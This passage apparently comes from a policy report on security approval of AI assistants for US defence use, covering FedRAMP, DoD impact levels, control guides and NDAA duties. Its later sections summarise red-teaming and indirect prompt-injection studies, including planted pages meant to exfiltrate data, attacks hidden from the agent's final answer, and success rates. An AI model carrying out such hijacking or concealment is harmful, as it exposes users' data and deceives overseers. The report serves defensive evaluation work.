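Finally, the team must monitor the system for as long as it runs. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll describes it as one of the parts of the framework that agencies carry out least consistently. A team must document significant changes and may have to submit them for another review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A vendor could replace the model behind the assistant several times a year. If the official has no staff to review each new version, the team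 must either delay it or decide for itself that the change is minor.

### FedRAMP and the faster route

The team can reuse evidence about a cloud service only if someone has assessed that service. For unclassified services, the General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An assessor examines the service once, and any agency can then use the results.

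FedRAMP long had three main sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 controls in the Low baseline, 323 in Moderate and 410 in High. A company usually needed an agency to sponsor it as well, and many agencies declined because of the cost and extra staff. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law at the end of 2022, and in July 2024 OMB told it to automate its reviews and list more services, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*.

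FedRAMP introduced a new route to authorization, called 20x, in March 2025. The older route, Rev5, relies mainly on long documents that describe a service at one point in time. Under 20x, a company uses automated checks, which it can keep running, to show that it meets a set of security outcomes. It does not need a sponsor.

In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) required each product to keep customers' data separate, have demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. GSA said 20x cut the process "from months to a few weeks", but ChatGPT Enterprise, the first product on the priority list, took just over four months. It joined the list on 2 September 2025 with a target of early November and was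 certified on 9 January 2026. A government shutdown accounts for about six weeks of that time.

### The 2026 rules and what a Class means

On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which replace "authorization" with "certification" and the three older levels with Classes A to D. FedRAMP wanted to stop companies from mistaking its "authorization" for a government-wide authorization to operate (ATO). It wrote in its January proposal that companies often made this mistake, and that some agency officials approved services without reading the security material.

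| Class | Nearest older level | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; it replaces a preliminary status called FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, public information and other very low-risk uses |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems |
| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any impact level |

Agencies can use Class B or C services in some higher-impact systems if they add their own safeguards. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* warns that the classes only loosely match the older levels, and it excludes classified systems even from Class D.

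A Class shows how much evidence a provider has promised to give agencies, and how often. FedRAMP explicitly says that it is not a security grade. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, mistakenly describes the Classes as levels of security. Some companies with excellent security choose Class A or B because the extra reporting for a higher Class would raise their prices. A Class B service could therefore be more secure than a Class D one, but an official would have less evidence of its security.

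The new rules took effect on 4 July 2026 and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, though some requirements already apply. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. Applications for 20x opened on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D, the equivalent of High, late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027, so companies that want that level still have to use Rev5.

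The rules also leave more decisions to the provider. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data are sensitive, and it expects government-approved encryption only for sensitive data. The provider documents where it uses that encryption, and each agency has to check whether this covers its own files. FedRAMP has also replaced the old plans for fixing known weaknesses with a list of accepted weaknesses, saying that providers mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for a long time. This is more honest, but it protects the basing files only if the team's authorizing official reads the list.

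### What the main AI products hold

FedRAMP describes its online Marketplace as the authoritative place to check a product's status. The Marketplace entries for two of the products below, *Gemini for Government* and *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, show their status in September and May 2026 respectively. The ChatGPT entry shows its status in November.

| Product | Route | Class | Certified | Authorizations listed |
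|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x Pilot | C (Moderate) | 9 January 2026 | 1 |
| Gemini for Government | 20x | B (Low) | 21 January 2026 | 2 |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | 20x | B (Low) | 1 February 2026 | 1 |

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "achieved FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization", adding that each agency would still make its own decision. The announcement was accurate in the terms FedRAMP then used, but FedRAMP now labels the certification "20x Pilot". According to its record of changes, FedRAMP started showing that label on 21 October to distinguish pilot certifications from full ones, and celebrated the first full 20x Class C certification on 2 November. The Gemini and Perplexity certifications presumably came from the pilot too, because applications for full Class B certification did not open until 31 August.

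The certification also covers less than the product's name suggests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate government versions of its commercial services, so an agency that signed up for the ordinary commercial product would not be using the certified one. The government version of ChatGPT supports only chat, and software that uses the model must connect through a designated government address.

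FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and Anthropic points out that a model is only a component of one. The same model could therefore run in both an approved service and an unapproved one, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model "has FedRAMP". Anthropic's application for officials, Claude for Government, has no Marketplace entry of its own. It runs inside a cloud that belongs to the software company Palantir and comes under Palantir's High authorization. Anthropic's *Claude for government* states that Claude Enterprise and the company's own programming service are not FedRAMP authorized, although agencies can use Claude models at the High level through Amazon's and Google's government clouds.

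Each authorization counted is a letter from an agency that has approved the product for its own use. One or two is very few for such well-known products. Agencies may be slow to send the letters, so actual use could be higher.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department rates cloud services on its own scale, based on how sensitive the data are. The scale has no Level 1 or 3 because the department merged them into Levels 2 and 4. Its published cloud guide stops at Level 6, but officials use "Level 7" for top-secret networks.

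| Level | What it may hold | An example from the basing study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other low-sensitivity data | A published map of the airfield at Site B |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | A draft cost estimate |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, and unclassified national security systems | The same estimate, if the department treats the study as a national security system |
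| 6 | Information classified up to secret | A secret report on the defences of Site C |
| 7 | Top-secret information | Intelligence from a source inside a host government |

The difference between Levels 4 and 5 depends largely on whether a system is a "national security system", one that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Some guidance lets commanders decide whether their systems qualify, and Carroll notes that they naturally tend to think their own systems are critical. Experienced programme managers often choose Level 5 from the start because moving up halfway through is more disruptive. This protects the data better, but some teams pay for controls their data may not need.

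A system with FedRAMP approval still needs the department's own approval. ChatGPT's commercial government version had been FedRAMP-certified since January when the department approved ChatGPT Mil in August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that months of security testing preceded the department's approval. Gemini for Government is certified only at Class B in the FedRAMP Marketplace but is cleared for Level 5 on GenAI.mil. These two approvals probably cover different hosting arrangements, so an official should not assume that approval for one arrangement extends to the other.

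### Why approval does not travel with the product

An ATO covers one system used for one mission. An office that used the basing team's software to analyse medical records would need a new ATO, because the users, documents and likely harm would differ. Carroll found that programme managers and contractors often mistake an approved cloud, or another team's ATO, for permission for their own work.

By the same reasoning, an official who approved a chat tool for drafting routine letters has not approved its use as the basing assistant. Connecting the tool to 40,000 internal documents and the open web creates risks that did not exist when the assessors examined it.

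The department wants officials to reuse one another's evidence, a practice called reciprocity. Under the law, agencies presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for reuse, though FedRAMP leaves the final decision to each agency's authorizing official. Carroll found that reuse often fails inside the military. Officials cannot search one another's records, so they may not know that a suitable assessment exists. If they find one, the original official has to grant access manually, and the receiving team has to work out which parts apply. The receiving official may also prefer different controls and has little incentive to trust a colleague's judgement. Because of these obstacles, programmes often give up on reuse and start again.

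If the basing study includes sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence whose source needs special protection, the Defense Department's official cannot authorise the system alone. The team also needs an ATO from the intelligence community, which has its own officials and paperwork.

### The dispute over speed

In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF" and called ATOs "archaic". The department has reportedly cut the time needed to bring an AI company onto classified networks from 18 months to less than three months.

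Figures for approval times are hard to interpret. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data on approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any step. Programme managers tend to count from the award of a contract, while authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete set of documents. A department could also shorten its approval times by approving companies that already have government clouds and experienced compliance staff, and Carroll found that most claims of rapid approval involved such companies. Access to a network does not necessarily include full permission to operate there, and it is unclear whether the companies that signed the May 2026 agreements have that permission.

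Carroll, a Space Force major, had no timing data, so relied on government documents, earlier audits and the accounts of people who work with the process. Carroll follows an imaginary drone programme through every step and concludes that the first half takes a disproportionate share of the time. New companies spend months finding an official, getting access to the right websites and learning what the official wants. In a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some took up to 36 months, and more than half had delays in getting credentials or access. The sample is small and comes from a firm that works on these approvals, but it supports the finding that much of the delay has little to do with examining security.

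Slow approval can also make systems less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that lengthy approvals keep newer, safer designs out of the company's government clouds. Delaying a repair leaves a known weakness open, and staff without an approved assistant may paste files into a public one. In the study's most dramatic example, a former intelligence officer said on a podcast that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for approval. The officer may be right, but this is weaker evidence because Carroll gives no details that would let a reader check it.

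Officials also have an incentive to wait, because they may be blamed for a breach but until recently nobody held them responsible for a delay. In the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the department to set deadlines for ATO decisions, explain delays in writing and offer a way to appeal. The department had already announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, which favours automation, continuous monitoring, reuse and a shorter list of critical controls. Carroll considers it too new to judge and expects it to help cloud-based software more than drones. The basing assistant would benefit.

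The argument for caution is that an approval may be the last chance to make a programme fix a problem. Some authorizing officials insist on every control at the start because they expect a programme to stop spending on security once it has its ATO. Programmes already go "authorizing official shopping", looking for an official who has time to review them, and may end up with one who asks for less evidence. If one approval counted across the whole department, the least demanding official could set its standard.

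The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the department, made the most far-reaching proposal to loosen the requirements. In January 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement for security compliance before approval and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military systems because a fine cannot undo a leak.

But a slow review can also miss the danger. The department approved Microsoft's "digital escorts", and a longer review would have helped only if a reviewer had asked who the escorts were supervising.

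Carroll makes five recommendations:

- Agencies should publish their critical controls and the responsibilities of each authorizing official.
- They should put security records in a standard format that software can read.
- Programmes should budget for automated AI red teams, which attack a system continuously to find its weaknesses.
- Agencies should experiment with AI agents that share assessments between departments, starting with low-risk unclassified systems.
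- The department should presume that an ATO from one service is valid in the others, except for a list of high-risk systems such as nuclear command.

The first two could save time without removing any check. An attacker would learn little from the published list of required controls, since it would not show how well any system meets them. The fifth depends heavily on the third, because automated attacks would have to catch problems that a second official might otherwise have found. Carroll acknowledges that AI testers can be wrong and that people may trust them too readily, but offers no trial showing how much the testers would miss.

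For the basing assistant, the presumption would be safest for the inherited controls. If the Army adopted the Air Force's assistant, it would use the same data centre, so a second inspection of the centre would add little. But the Army's documents, users and file permissions would be new, and an automated attacker might lack information about which Army officers should be barred from reading the price note.

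## Do the security rules reach the model itself?

Official security rules protect the computers and files around a model fairly well, but they are much weaker against text that changes what the model does. NIST wrote most of its controls for ordinary software. One of them, SI-10, requires a system to check that each input has the expected form. A program that takes a date can reject anything else. The basing assistant takes prose, so a web page containing a hostile written instruction would pass the check.

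Many older controls still work, including least privilege (AC-6) and encryption, which protects a file of model weights as well as it protects a spreadsheet. The basing team struggles to pick the relevant controls from NIST's catalogue, work out what each one means for a model, and decide what would count as proof that the control works.

### Two lists of attacks

Engineers need agreed names for attacks before they can match controls to them. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a widely used list of attack techniques called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It groups techniques by the stage of an attack, from studying the target to stealing data. EchoLeak combined several of these techniques, including prompt injection and the theft of data through the model's answer. With shared names, a vendor can report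 which techniques it tested for, and an official can see which are missing. MITRE includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks, so an entry shows that a technique is possible but not that it is common.

NIST has its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists as final from 24 March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, such as disrupting a service, corrupting its output or extracting private data, and gives each attack a code. It separates predictive models, which score or classify things, from generative models, which produce text or images. Indirect prompt injection has its own entry among the attacks on generative models.

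### The Defense Department's Tailoring Guide

The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) links attacks to controls. The first version appeared in July 2024, and the second, a year later, added controls for assessing models themselves. The Guide covers the phases of an AI system's life cycle and suggests controls for most of them. The counts below include "enhancements", optional refinements of a control.

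| Phase | Threats listed | Controls suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | 1: a compromised supply chain | 15 |
| Development | 4, including poisoned training data and unauthorised access | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23, including theft of the model, denial of service and "Injection Attacks" | About 120 |
| Monitoring | 3: evasion, floods of junk data, and requests meant to run up costs | 5 |
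| Decommissioning | None | None, but the text requires staff to destroy the data, weights and test results |

The department took most of these threats from ATLAS, but the Guide never mentions prompt injection by name. An experienced assessor would probably read "Injection Attacks" as including it, but someone trained on databases might think of SQL injection and look for safeguards against that instead. Some of the 23 entries are steps in an attack that do no harm in themselves, such as "Verify Attack", in which an attacker checks that a method works.

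The Guide maps threats to controls only loosely. It sets all 23 deployment threats against a single paragraph of general advice, followed by the full list of controls for that phase, so an official who wants to know which control prevents the theft of a model has to work it out. The deployment list also omits all the logging controls, which appear only under development. A deployed system should get most of those from the department's ordinary requirements, but a team using the Guide as a checklist could miss how much it depends on logs to notice repeated injection attempts.

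The Guide separates the model from the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it and supplies computing power, storage and monitoring. The infrastructure needs an ATO. The model needs only a lighter review, called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's authorization package. The evidence should cover where the model came from, how its developer trained it, what changed between versions, and how it performed in scans and tests.

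Adding a new model to an approved system therefore does not usually require a new ATO, although the authorizing official can demand one if the risk has changed. This suits vendors that release several models a year. It also makes the lighter review more important, because a new version could be easier to hijack than the old one even if nothing else in the system has changed. Scanners mainly check software for known flaws and would not detect the difference. The Guide acknowledges that there is no standard answer to how much evidence is enough.

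Authorizing officials are also "not responsible for model performance", although performance should inform their decisions. This division makes sense when a model is merely mediocre, but it works badly for policy analysis, where a wrong date for the runway at Site B could come from poor performance or from a planted page. If the security staff leave accuracy to the model's testers, and the testers use only clean documents, nobody checks for planted pages.

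Much of the Guide assumes that the department develops its own models. It assigns duties to the data engineers who prepare the training data and to the team that tests and hardens the model. On GenAI.mil, the vendors do that work. The department can ask them for evidence of it, and the Guide recommends writing security standards into contracts, but officials cannot inspect a training environment unless the vendor gives them access.

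The Guide does address one problem that ordinary access controls miss. It recommends that teams review an AI system's output, at least whenever they renew its authorization, and consider whether the output needs a higher security rating than they first gave the system. It also recommends that data security plans consider the risk that harmless items will reveal something sensitive when combined. For the basing team, this would mean checking a sample of the assistant's summaries for any that give away the shortlist.

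### Guidance or requirement?

DoD describes the Guide's content as "tailoring guidance and best practices". Each team chooses the controls it considers appropriate and feasible. The team still needs an authorization to operate (ATO) and must record where it departed from the normal requirements and which weaknesses remain. The Guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though teams should use it in their annual reviews.

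Leaving teams some choice makes sense because a camera system that recognises vehicles and an assistant that reads policy papers face different attacks. Applying every suggestion to both would waste months. But the team that chooses also wants its system approved quickly. Two offices could use the same model for similar purposes and check very different things, which would make it even harder for one official to rely on another's assessment.

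The department has since made following the guidance a condition for AI services used to develop proprietary software. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction on the department's software and how it is made, was approved on 31 August and took effect on 8 September. It allows offices to use an AI service for this purpose only if the service has formal approval and was "developed with AI cybersecurity requirements as defined in" the Guide. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it will neither share government data or prompts nor use them to train outside models, and it must allow designated officials to audit use of the service.

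The instruction refers to requirements, but the Guide mostly offers options, so it is unclear what a supplier has to show. An official could ask for evidence on every relevant control or accept a short list that the supplier chose. Most commercial coding assistants were built for the general market, so their developers may never have worked from the Guide.

The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record the models and versions they used. These rules are sensible for programmers, but they produce an odd result for the basing team. If a contractor used an AI coding service to write the software that connects the assistant to its document store, that service would have to meet the Guide's requirements, but those requirements would not apply to the assistant, which reads all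 40,000 documents. A separate paragraph requires performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability", which might include the assistant, but it lets each office define the benchmarks.

### Matching four attacks to controls

An assessor can still build a useful set of checks from the existing catalogue. The Guide does not pair individual threats with individual controls, so the pairings below are an interpretation of its lists.

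| Attack | Relevant controls | Evidence to ask for | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), control of data flows (AC-4), least privilege (AC-6) | Results of a test in which planted pages tried to send out the price note, and a list of every address the assistant can contact | Planted text that slants the memo without triggering any forbidden action |
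| Backdoor | Provenance (SR-4), supply-chain risk assessment (RA-3(1)), integrity checks (SI-7) | Signed records of the training data and starting model, and proof that the running weights match the tested ones | A backdoor added before the developer signed the model, and triggers that nobody tried |
| Over-broad retrieval | Access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6), security labels (AC-16) | A recent permissions audit, and a test by a user who is barred from the Site C file | Files that staff share wrongly after the audit, and harmless files that reveal a secret together |
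| Stolen weights | Encryption of stored data (SC-28), separation of duties (AC-5), system monitoring (SI-4) | A list of everyone who can copy the weights, and the alert raised when a tester tried to export them | Theft from the vendor's commercial network, and imitation of the model by someone who sends it many questions |

A team could satisfy the wording of several of these controls with a written policy. The evidence in the third column is harder to produce because someone has to run a test or check the vendor's records. It is also more useful because each item could show that the control has failed.

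Stolen weights matter to the department even when the vendor owns the model. A thief could practise injection attacks on an exact copy, or try to extract any classified text the vendor trained it on. But the department's authorization covers only the system it uses. The vendor may keep the same or very similar weights on a commercial network that the department's assessor has no authority to inspect.

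### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has promised more specific guidance through control overlays, which adapt its catalogue to one kind of system. It started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 to follow the president's order on terminology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: assistants based on language models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

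In early December 2026, the project page had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish full drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the end of June. The overlay for generative models, which the basing team needs, comes next. The overlay for agents comes last, although defence staff are already building agents without this guidance. NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

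According to the outline, NIST staff match each attack in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, note which controls an organisation should already have, and adapt them to the type of AI. They worked through 11 controls as examples and proposed no changes to the requirements themselves. They would rewrite the explanatory discussion for all 11 and, for vulnerability scanning, also recommend settings that an organisation normally chooses.

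NIST therefore seems to think that the existing controls are broad enough and mainly need explaining. This is convincing for least privilege, which the outline applies to models and data pipelines as well as to people. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because a better explanation of SI-10 would not make its check work on prose. However, the outline covers predictive models, such as those that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The generative overlay may need bigger changes, and NIST has invited suggestions for new controls.

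The basing team would have to adapt the overlays somewhat even if they were finished. NIST assumes a system in which a breach would cause moderate harm, but the team rated integrity as high. NIST has said it will reconsider this assumption.

NIST is also developing the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A preliminary draft from December 2025 covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile helps managers set priorities across an organisation, but an assessor deciding whether one assistant leaks the price note would still need the overlays or the Guide.

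### What Congress required in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, is more specific about the threats than the Guide is. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity that addresses prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering, data leakage, attempts to extract a model, malicious model files and supply-chain attacks. The department also had to review its existing practices and report on the gaps, including the risks from unauthorised AI software and foreign models.

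U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then impose it on contractors through procurement rules. The framework covers model weights, training data and source code, and applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. Its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of a national security system. This could close part of the gap in protection against weight theft, because the rules would apply on the vendor's own premises.

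The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team, led by the Defense Department's chief AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing models. The department must then use that method on every "major" AI system.

| Section | Duty | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 | No known public announcement |
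| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices | 31 August 2026 | No known public announcement |
| 1513 | Security framework and contractor rules | None | No deadline to meet |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1533 | Name lead organisations for AI applications | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment method | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
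| 1533 | Assess all major systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The department may have met some of these deadlines privately, because the law requires it to report to congressional committees, not to the public. In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still to come. The department approved the software instruction on the day the report was due, and the instruction refers developers to the 2025 Guide for AI security requirements, which weakly suggests that no newer policy had replaced the Guide.

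Section 1513 has a different problem, because one of the schemes it was meant to build on is partly on hold. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect certain government information. In *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new rules to influence security standards well beyond defence. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner. The department could still write the AI framework while that phase is suspended.

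Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits of section 1513 against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the department will weigh them evenly. They cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo, in which he argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They urge Congress to check how carefully the department makes the comparison.

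Section 1533 may also miss systems like the basing assistant. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military operations or the department's other work. It must also be tied to an information system where a breach would do serious damage. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but a separate assistant for 30 analysts does not, even if its answer determines where the department builds a base. Basumallik and colleagues similarly note that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. They add that developers release new frontier models many times a year, while the assessment method is not due until 18 months after the law passed.

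The department may not have enough staff for the work. The office that leads the section 1533 team also oversees "responsible AI", the department's programme to make AI safe and trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the office lacked staff for that programme and had trouble coordinating it. In February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten responsible-AI posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The assessment team may still succeed, because it can borrow people from other parts of the department, but the office that leads it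 is short of people with relevant experience.

### Proposals for 2027

The House of Representatives passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026, by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the bill for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. If one office found that a planted web page had fooled its AI assistant, the programme could warn other offices using the same model. The Guide has no equivalent, since it leaves monitoring to each system's owners.

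The House committee's June version also contained a framework for approving and deploying models faster on the department's shared platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee proposed making the Risk Management Framework work the same way in every military service and setting up a department-wide system for deploying agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A common process would help the basing team reuse evidence from another service. Faster approval would also help, but only if someone had first decided what evidence a model needs.

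A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In July the Senate failed to start debate on its own defence bill, partly because of a dispute over military action against Iran. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a vote on a large package that might include the defence bill alongside government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Negotiators had not released a text, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026), so it was unclear which AI provisions would survive. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, it will lapse, and the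 Democrats, who will then control both houses, would have to start again.

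## How are models attacked in testing, and what can a test prove?

Much of the evidence about a model's security will come from red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how they set up the test.

| Choice | In a test of the basing assistant | Why it matters |
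|---|---|---|
| System under test | The model with its system prompt, documents, web search and filters | A test of the model alone leaves out the filters and the permissions |
| Attacker's access | Can publish a web page but cannot see the analyst's conversation | An attacker who sees the conversation can fit the hostile text to it |
| Goal | Send the note on price to an outside address | A model may be readier to do something harmless |
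| Scoring | Software checks whether the price left the system | This check would miss a page that only slanted the memo |
| Attempts | 300 pages, each tried once | A persistent attacker could try many more |

To measure whether a planted page slanted a memo, testers would have to run the same question with and without the page and compare the recommendations. Most public tests count forbidden actions instead, because software can recognise those reliably.

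### The main public tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of whether planted text could hijack an agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks on which researchers later tested CaMeL and Progent. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems that the testers had not used to develop them.

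The testers also looked separately at five attack goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the theft succeeded much less often than some of the others. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. For the basing team, even a low success rate for stealing the price note would matter more than a high rate for sending a harmless email.

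Gray Swan, an American AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger test in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, simulated tools and rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the two governments' institutes could rule on appeals.

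The competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The organisers reported higher rates because they divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. An official comparing two vendors' figures should therefore check what each vendor divided by. The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Between 10 and 100 attempts were enough to make most models break their rules in nearly every scenario.

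In a pilot that the Defense Department's CDAO announced in January 2025 and ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice in military medicine. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Without the number of attempts, this total does not show how often the models failed, and the participants were not imitating a spy or a thief. But people who know the subject can find errors that security specialists would miss. An airfield engineer, for instance, might notice that the assistant had given an impossible repair date for Site B.

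In one of several successors to the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer for concealment. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

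The rules gave the attackers more information than a foreign intelligence service would normally have. The attackers saw the whole conversation before writing the hostile text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Calling them an upper bound seems too reassuring, because the rates average skilled attackers with beginners and count every failed experiment, so a good attacker would do better.

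The 44 attacks chosen from those that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models in the competition, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model the basing team uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one available.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help buyers understand the risks of different models. But they must be repeated often, and Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection has entered its model Beam in a new Gray Swan contest that offers large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Such agents are closer to what a government buys than a model tested alone.

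### Results on newer models

Developers now train AI models to attack other models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an attacker that learned by competing against models trained to resist it. In OpenAI's copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. It does worse when the hostile text arrives through tools and outside content, which is the danger for the basing assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% for those attacks.

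Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on attack tests, although it is not among the companies in the May 2026 classified agreements. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures. Anthropic gave attack success rates for different kinds of agent and for up to 200 attempts, OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google gave only relative improvements. A department that uses ChatGPT Mil or Gemini may have to ask the vendor for the kind of results that Anthropic publishes online.

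Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much test results depend on the attacker. Attacks from a fixed set of 1,804, taken from past competitions, succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts only 1.0% of the time. The report also covers tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade and ran it on the same scenarios. The figures below are for models that reason step by step before answering.

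| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with outside text screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

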